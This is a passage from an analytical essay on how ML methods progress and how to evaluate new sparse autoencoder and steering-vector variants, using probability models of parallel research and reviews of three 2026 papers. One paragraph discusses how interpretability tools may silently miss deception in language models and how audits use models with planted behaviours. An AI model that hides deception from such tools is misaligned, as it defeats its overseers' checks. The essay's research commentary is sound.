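| From LSTMs, an older kind of network, to Transformers | 352-fold |
| A better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold |
| All the other changes they counted | 2.6-fold |

The first two account for 88 per cent of the total, measured on a logarithmic scale because the savings multiply. Both matter more as models get larger. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that in these experiments the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 6.3-fold to 26-fold as compute increased 30-fold.

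The 352-fold estimate is uncertain because it extrapolates from LSTM experiments that used less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute it applies to. Epoch AI considers the extrapolation very bold but thinks that data quality and a few scale-dependent changes were both important. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by contrast, treats the bias towards large scale as conclusively shown.

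Work since 2025 therefore attributes most of the progress to better data and a few large changes, and less to the many small ones. But these studies mostly measure compute savings, so they miss some of the other benefits of small changes. Gundlach and colleagues point out that RMSNorm and learning-rate schedules save little compute but make training more reliable. Patel and Han think the main contribution of model research was making much larger training runs possible. BatchTopK similarly helps by reducing the amount of tuning needed.

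In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge saw signs that algorithms were starting to contribute more, including the spread of a new optimiser called Muon. *OmniOpt* (2026), a later comparison of optimisers, found that Muon's ranking depends on the architecture and that SOAP, another newer optimiser, did well more consistently.

### What one more attempt adds

If most variants fail and a few become standard, it makes sense for several groups to try. The question is how many. Suppose that independent groups work on the same problem, each succeeds with probability $p$, and one success is enough to win a prize of 1. The $n$th attempt matters only if all the earlier ones fail, so it adds

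$$p(1-p)^{n-1}$$

With $p = 0.2$, the second attempt adds 0.16, nearly as much as the first, but the tenth adds only about 0.03.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose every group relies on the same assumption, which has a 50 per cent chance of being true. If it is true, each group succeeds with probability 0.4; if it is false, they all fail. Each group's overall chance is still 0.2, but the $n$th attempt now adds $0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.6^{n-1}$ to the probability that at least one group succeeds.

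| Attempt | Added value if independent | Added value with a shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Second | 0.160 | 0.120 |
| Fifth | 0.082 | 0.026 |
| Tenth | 0.027 | 0.002 |
| All ten together | 0.893 | 0.497 |

The SAE variants are closer to the right-hand column. Many of them came from the same few people, and they all assume that a sparse sum of fixed directions captures the concepts a model uses. If that assumption is wrong, a new activation function won't fix the method.

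The formula also leaves out some benefits of overlap, such as checking an earlier result. Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that a reported improvement is real, and that a replication would confirm a real improvement 80 per cent of the time and a false one 5 per cent of the time. A successful replication would raise the reader's confidence to 94 per cent and a failed one would lower it to 17 per cent, so either result would help people decide what to use.

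Later groups can also learn from earlier failures. If the first group's explanation of what went wrong raises the second group's chance of success from 0.2 to 0.25, the second attempt adds $0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.20$ to the chance that at least one group succeeds, as much as the first attempt did. The discovery of feature absorption helped the designers of Matryoshka SAEs in this way, but other groups can't learn from failures that nobody publishes.

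Finally, a second success has some value if the solutions differ. If the quality of a solution is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average quality is 0.5 for one solution and 0.67 for the better of two. Two solutions might also suit different tasks, as N-pairs did.

### Kitcher's argument and the cost of crowding

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher examined how scientists should divide themselves between approaches. If they all chose the one with the best evidence, nobody would try the second-best, and the whole community would fail if the first turned out to be wrong. Kitcher argued that the desire for credit can help, because a scientist who takes a less crowded approach has a better chance of being the one who succeeds with it.

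The same reasoning supports some overlap. Suppose two problems have equal prizes, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.2 on problem A and 0.1 on problem B. The second group to work on A adds 0.16 to the chance of solving it, while the first group to work on B adds only 0.10, so it would be a mistake to spread groups as widely as possible. But a fifth group on A would add only 0.08, so that group should work on B instead.

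Credit doesn't spread people out enough in this example. If eight groups work on A and each is equally likely to get the credit for a success, each can expect

$$\frac{1 - 0.8^8}{8} \approx 0.104$$

A group that moved to B alone could expect to win 0.1 of a prize, so each group sensibly stays on A and nobody works on B. Together the eight groups win 0.83 of a prize on average. They would win 0.94 with five groups on A and three on B. If the attempts on A also depend on the shared assumption from the table, the best split is three on A and five on B.

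Something like this may have happened in machine learning. *ArchitectureIQ* (2026) describes a field that has concentrated on models and training procedures and studied datasets less systematically, yet Patel and Han found that better data saved over three times as much compute. The comparison isn't exact, since they tested small models, which may benefit more from carefully filtered data. Published research also seems to have neglected data more than industry has. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it.

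For SAEs, the neglected problems probably included checking the benchmarks, choosing latents for steering, and questioning the assumption that each token's latents are independent of the previous token's. Chanin's audit of the benchmarks came about two years after the wave of variants began, and an earlier audit might have been more useful than another activation function. Fundamentally different approaches to AI safety may also have received less attention, but there is no good data on what the same researchers would otherwise have done.

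The effort spent on variants is easy to exaggerate, however, because dictionary design is a minority of SAE research and small SAEs take little compute to train. Variants mainly take up researchers' time, and a newcomer who spends six weeks on one might not have been ready to work on a harder problem.

### How well the comparison fits alignment

The model of parallel attempts assumes that people can recognise a success. In metric learning they can, because the images have labels. SAE researchers have no comparable labels, so recognising a success is much harder for them.

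Suppose ten groups each have a 0.2 chance of producing a method that works, so two succeed on average. A test passes every method that works and 30 per cent of those that don't. On average, two successes and 2.4 failures pass, so only 45 per cent of the methods that pass work. Doubling the number of groups leaves that percentage unchanged, but halving the share of failures that pass raises it to 63 per cent. Past a certain point, a field with weak tests gains more from improving the tests than from producing more methods.

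Weak tests also remove the benefit of having several solutions. In the earlier example, the better of two solutions averages 0.67, but someone who can't tell which is better and picks at random gets 0.5 on average.

*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how AI researchers use the same metrics to judge systems and to improve them, which allows fast progress without much theory. This approach works well only when the metric tracks the real goal, and it can fail even in ordinary language modelling. Zhao and colleagues tested a change that raised a model's prediction loss by only 2.4 per cent but lowered its accuracy by 16 percentage points. They noticed the drop because they could run accuracy tests. An SAE researcher who sees a better sparsity-fidelity curve often has no equally trustworthy test to run.

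Steering vectors fit the comparison better, because a researcher can read the steered text, compare it with the result of a simple prompt and see whether the vector helped. This may be why researchers took only months to discover that much of the apparent gain from newer training losses came from training the baseline badly, the same mistake that Musgrave and colleagues found in metric learning. The comparison fits less well when the aim is to make a model honest, because an answer can look honest without being honest.

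Small re-tests can also miss real improvements. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) compared architectures in 64 training runs on 1 to 2 trillion tokens and found differences that barely showed in runs on 100 billion tokens. Artificial tasks revealed some differences that even the large runs missed, at 100 to 1,000 times lower cost per run. Most SAE comparisons use models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and Matryoshka's advantage on absorption grew with dictionary size. A variant that looks redundant in a small test might therefore still matter at a larger scale. Artificial data could help here too, but synthetic tests of SAEs don't yet produce a consistent ranking.

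Mistakes also have different consequences. A recommender that doesn't work loses customers, so its owner will probably notice, but a tool that misses deception in a language model may give no sign of failure, because its result looks the same as when there is no deception to find. Researchers can check such tools on models with planted behaviours, as Sheshadri and colleagues did in *AuditBench*, but a planted behaviour may be easier or harder to find than one that arises on its own.

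## How to judge a new variant

Readers usually have to decide whether a new variant is worth using before anyone but its developers has tested it. The seven questions below can help, and are listed roughly in order of how easily a reader can answer them from the paper alone.

1. Does the change alter the function, the training or only the notation? Gated and JumpReLU SAEs have equivalent encoders, so a reader should look for the reason for any gain in how they are trained.
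2. Did the researchers tune the older method as carefully, and match it on sparsity or steering strength? Much of the apparent gain from newer steering losses came from a badly trained baseline.
3. Is the gain larger than the variation across seeds? On some SAEBench scores, each of three seeds gave a different winner.
4. Does a random control do as well? If it does, the score is poor evidence that the method learned what its inventors say it learned.
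5. Does a task outcome improve against the best simple method? An SAE can beat every earlier SAE at detecting harmful requests and still lose to a linear probe.
6. Does removing the new part remove the gain? Papers often change several things at once, as the TopK paper did.
7. Does the variant save cost or explain an earlier failure? BatchTopK saves tuning, and the study of absorption led to Matryoshka.

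### An SAE that preserves linear readouts

Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, changes only the training loss. The aim is that a linear probe retrained on the SAE's reconstructions should make the same predictions as one trained on the original activations. For $n$ activations stacked in a matrix $X$ and a list of target values $y$, a probe with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights predicts $K_X y$, where

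$$K_X = X(X^\top X + n\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top$$

The new loss term is the squared difference between $K_X y$ and $K_{\hat X} y$, relative to the size of $K_X y$. In the language-model experiments, the targets are random, so training needs no labels.

Squared error alone isn't enough to judge a new variant, because two SAEs with the same error can affect a probe differently. Suppose the activations are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. One SAE reconstructs them as $(1.5,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and another as $(1,0)$ and $(0,1.5)$. Both have a squared error of 0.25 and use one latent per input. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a probe trained on the original activations to pick out the first input outputs 0.50 for that input. Retrained on the reconstructions, it outputs 0.69 with the first SAE and 0.50 with the second. For a probe trained to pick out the second input, the results are reversed.

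Deshpande trained three pairs of BatchTopK SAEs on GPT-2 small. The two SAEs in each pair had the same starting weights, data order and optimiser, but only one used the new term. Deshpande chose the term's coefficient from a separate set of runs, using a rule fixed in advance. This well-matched comparison also shows the effect of removing the term.

| Test | Effect of the new term |
|---|---|
| Difference in probe predictions on held-out data | 10.6–11.4% smaller |
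| Squared reconstruction error | 0.1–0.3% lower |
| Distortion of GPT-2's predictions on ordinary text | 1.0–2.6% lower |
| Accuracy at completing a sentence with the right name | 0.9–2.4 points lower |
| AUC of probes on five latents (one pair, on Pythia-160M) | 0.0039 lower |
| Time per SAE training step | 21% longer |

The main gain varied by less than one percentage point between pairs, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But the new term directly trains the quantity that improved, and the results on other tests are mixed.

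The 95 per cent interval for the loss on concept probes runs from −0.0069 to −0.0012. It accounts for the choice of concepts but not for variation from retraining, because Deshpande trained only one pair for this test. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reports a standard deviation of about 0.002 in five-latent AUC across five seeds of BatchTopK SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B. If Pythia SAEs vary as much, two equally good ones would differ by 0.0039 or more about one time in six. Sharing starting weights may reduce this variation. The result is therefore weak evidence of harm, but it makes a large improvement unlikely.

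The obvious simple alternative is to train a probe on the original activation, which has no reconstruction error. So preserving readouts is useful only to someone who has to work from the SAE's output. Deshpande also trained dense probes on the Pythia reconstructions, and the probes performed about equally well with either SAE.

The paper has no frozen-decoder control and no full test on a larger model. It also doesn't show whether a simpler, fixed reweighting of the squared error would work as well, because none of the reweighted SAEs matched the new one closely enough in reconstruction.

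### An SAE without an encoder

Vafaii and colleagues change the function itself. Their method, BeFOND, has no encoder. It starts with a guess about which latents are on and revises it over several steps for each activation. In the simplest version, the steps settle where

$$u_i = u_{0,i} + \phi_i \cdot x - \tfrac{1}{2}\|\phi_i\|^2 - \sum_{j \neq i} (\phi_i \cdot \phi_j)\, r_j$$

Here $u_i$ is the log-odds that latent $i$ is on, $u_{0,i}$ is its value before accounting for the activation $x$, $\phi_i$ is the latent's direction, and $r_j$ is the probability that latent $j$ is on. The last term lowers the odds of a latent when an overlapping one already accounts for the evidence. If $\phi_i \cdot \phi_j = 2$ and $r_j$ rises from 0 to 1, a log-odds of 1 for latent $i$ falls to −1, so the probability that it is on falls from 73 to 27 per cent.

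The team proves that, when directions overlap, an encoder that applies a fixed function to one weighted sum per latent can't generally compute these probabilities exactly. The proof assumes on-off latents and random noise, and it covers ReLU, Gated and JumpReLU SAEs, and BatchTopK with a fixed threshold. BeFOND also changes the training so that the directions of rare latents are learned about as fast as those of common ones.

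The main comparison uses layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and 50 million training tokens, with three seeds for BeFOND and five for each baseline. The table compares BeFOND with the better of BatchTopK and Matryoshka on each metric.

| Metric | BeFOND, 16,000 latents | Best baseline | BeFOND, 524,000 latents | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.786 | 0.731 | 0.827 | 0.748 |
| One-latent probing, accuracy | 0.771 | 0.768 | 0.789 | 0.774 |
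| One-latent probing, AUC | 0.781 | 0.798 | 0.805 | 0.803 |
| Five-latent probing, accuracy | 0.812 | 0.814 | 0.817 | 0.814 |

With this many seeds, the smallest reliable difference in one-latent accuracy is about 0.006 for the smaller dictionary and 0.004 for the larger one. BeFOND's accuracy lead is therefore reliable only for the larger dictionary, and BeFOND is clearly worse on AUC for the smaller one. Its RAVEL lead is far larger than the noise at both sizes. RAVEL and this version of probing are among the few metrics that could distinguish similar SAEs in an audit of SAEBench by David Chanin, who is also a BeFOND author.

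The tuning is harder to judge. For each baseline, the team reported the better of two sparsity targets, which favours the baselines. But they used one learning rate for the baselines at every size, while varying BeFOND's settings with dictionary size. They also reported target L0 values for the baselines but not for BeFOND, which matters because SAEs with a higher L0 tend to do better on RAVEL.

Repeated inference alone doesn't explain the gain. Another method that also repeats inference, but uses a standard optimiser for the dictionary, scored only 0.685 on RAVEL at the larger size. On artificial data with heavily overlapping features, letting latents suppress each other raised the similarity between learned and true features from 0.28 to 0.69, though this test used only one seed. The team didn't report the same test on Gemma.

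The paper emphasises that BeFOND needs little training data. With 524,000 latents, it matched a Gemma Scope SAE on one-latent accuracy after about 6 million tokens, whereas Google DeepMind trained that SAE on 8 billion. But the BatchTopK baseline also roughly matched the SAE, at 0.773 against 0.7735, after 50 million tokens. BeFOND takes 12 to 14 times as long per token. At the measured speeds, its 6 million tokens would take about 99 minutes on eight GPUs, compared with about 58 minutes for BatchTopK's 50 million. These token counts exclude the 500 million tokens both methods used to compute statistics for rescaling the activations. The case for BeFOND therefore rests on better latents in large dictionaries, since the paper does not yet show that it needs less compute to train.

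Because BeFOND has no encoder to train, researchers could easily freeze a random dictionary as a control and measure how well inference performs alone. The paper doesn't report this control or a comparison with dense probes, and its language-model results come from a single layer.

### Steering only the prompt

In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) make two changes to trained steering vectors. They train the strength $\alpha$ together with the vector $v$, so nobody has to choose $\alpha$ afterwards. They also add $\alpha v$ to only the first two and last two tokens of the prompt, instead of to every token.

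Training the strength doesn't expand what the method can express, since only the product $\alpha v$ reaches the model. It changes how that product moves during a training step:

$$\Delta(\alpha v) = (\Delta\alpha)\,v + \alpha\,(\Delta v) + (\Delta\alpha)(\Delta v)$$

Bao and colleagues work out how the starting values and learning rates should scale with the model's width so that all three terms stay useful. Steering only the prompt changes the function.

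They tested both changes on AxBench, with 500 concepts for each Gemma model and 100 for Qwen2.5-32B:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RePS, with the strength chosen afterwards | 0.756 | 0.892 | 0.947 |
| Trained strength, every token | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 |
| Trained strength, prompt only | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |

The rows almost isolate the effect of each change, but the versions with a trained steering strength also leave out the part of RePS that trains a vector to suppress a concept. On Qwen, most of the gain came from steering only the prompt.

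The main scores use one training seed. When Bao and colleagues re-evaluated RePS on Gemma-2-9B, its score ranged from 0.831 to 0.906, averaging 0.877, depending only on which instructions they used to choose the steering strength. The new method's 0.905 falls within that range. Judging by the variation between concepts, it beats that average by only about 1.2 standard errors, compared with about three on Qwen.

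RePS would score 1.022 on Gemma-2-9B and 1.138 on Qwen if the researchers chose each strength on the test instructions, both higher than the new method's scores. Those figures are too favourable, because picking the best of many strengths on the test itself inflates the score. But they suggest that RePS loses a lot from choosing a strength on just five instructions, and that a larger set might close part of the gap.

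The strongest result is that steering only the prompt kept much more control than steering every token at half strength, with about the same loss of arithmetic accuracy. Without steering, Qwen answered 97 per cent of a set of arithmetic problems correctly. Steering every token cut this to 7 per cent, but halving the strength brought it back to 78 per cent, close to the 79 per cent for prompt-only steering. To test control, the team rewrote instructions to forbid the concept. The half-strength vectors then scored 0.141 and the prompt-only vectors 0.775, which suggests that prompt-only steering is not just weaker steering.

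Prompting preserved even more accuracy (93 per cent) but scored only 0.125 when the instructions forbade the concept. On ordinary instructions, prompting still clearly beats the new method on Gemma-2-9B, and the two differ by about one standard error on Qwen. A developer would therefore have reason to prefer the new vectors mainly when users may try to override the prompt.

How much tuning the method saves depends on how many vectors someone needs. Bao and colleagues estimate that finding good settings for a layer takes up to 768 extra training runs, after which each vector needs 14 fewer tests of different strengths. If a training run takes no more compute than a test, the method would break even after about 55 vectors. Someone who needs only a few vectors would do better with the old procedure unless suitable settings already exist.

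The concepts are mostly topics and kinds of text, so the results don't show whether the method can make a model more honest. On prompts of about 1,000 tokens, the method steered better than the every-token version on Qwen but worse on both Gemma models. The lack of a random-vector control matters less here, because an answer that leaves out the concept scores zero.

### When the questions disagree

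Deshpande's SAE does well on matching and seeds but hasn't clearly succeeded on a task. That could mean the fault it fixes doesn't matter, or that current tests can't detect the repair. Smith and colleagues found that probes lost 0.002 of AUC on familiar data when they used an SAE's reconstruction. If the new loss term removed 11 per cent of that drop, the gain would be about 0.0002, which is too small to measure. On unfamiliar data, where the drop was 0.048, the gain would be about 0.005, which a precise test might detect. The choice of task can therefore determine whether a variant appears useful, though these estimates assume that AUC improves in proportion to the probe predictions.

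Anyone could defend a useless variant by saying that the right test doesn't exist yet. This defence is more convincing when someone has measured the problem independently of the proposed fix, and when the inventors say what result would count as failure. Matryoshka SAEs met the first condition, because other researchers had already described and measured feature absorption.

It is also impossible to match two methods on everything. BeFOND looks very efficient by token count but slow by time per token. Which comparison matters depends on whether producing activations or training the SAE takes more compute.

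Random controls can also make a useful method look useless. When a control scores well, as the frozen-decoder SAEs did, the reason may be that the metric is limited, not that the method is useless.

Negative results can be as valuable as a new method. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* found that better inference didn't recover the true features if the dictionary stayed the same. Vafaii and colleagues cite this as a reason to improve dictionary learning as well as inference. Deshpande also tried the new loss with JumpReLU, but L0 missed its target at every setting, and in some cases half the latents or more were dead. The paper therefore draws no conclusion about JumpReLU, rather than reporting whichever setting looked best.

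### Judging early and judging late

When a paper appears, a reader can check its mathematics, baselines, seeds and compute use, but can't know whether the result will hold in other settings. The reader must decide whether the method is worth trying. Two years later, it is better to ask whether results, tools or knowledge would be worse without it.

The Gated SAE shows how both answers can be right. Anyone training SAEs in April 2024 had good reason to use it, even though JumpReLU soon replaced it. Its lasting value is mostly the evidence it gave about why ReLU SAEs did badly.

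Later evidence can also reverse a favourable first impression. Vafaii and colleagues describe how SAEs based on matching pursuit showed promise on hierarchical concepts in 2025. That December, Chanin found that on Gemma-2-2B these SAEs reconstructed activations better than ordinary SAEs but did worse at probing and took much longer to train. Chanin advised against them as a first choice.

Waiting to judge a variant doesn't remove every bias. A variant may see little use because its code isn't available, as happened with Anthropic's way of training JumpReLU SAEs. Part of a variant can also stay in use after its name disappears, as with the starting weights from the TopK paper. A later review should therefore check whether people use any of its parts, as well as the full method.

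The most useful follow-up evidence would differ for each of the three 2026 papers. Deshpande's loss needs a test with probes on unfamiliar data, across several training seeds. BeFOND needs another team to compare it with well-tuned baselines given the same computing time. Prompt-only steering needs repeat training runs, a better search over steering strengths for the older vectors, and tests on behaviours such as honesty.
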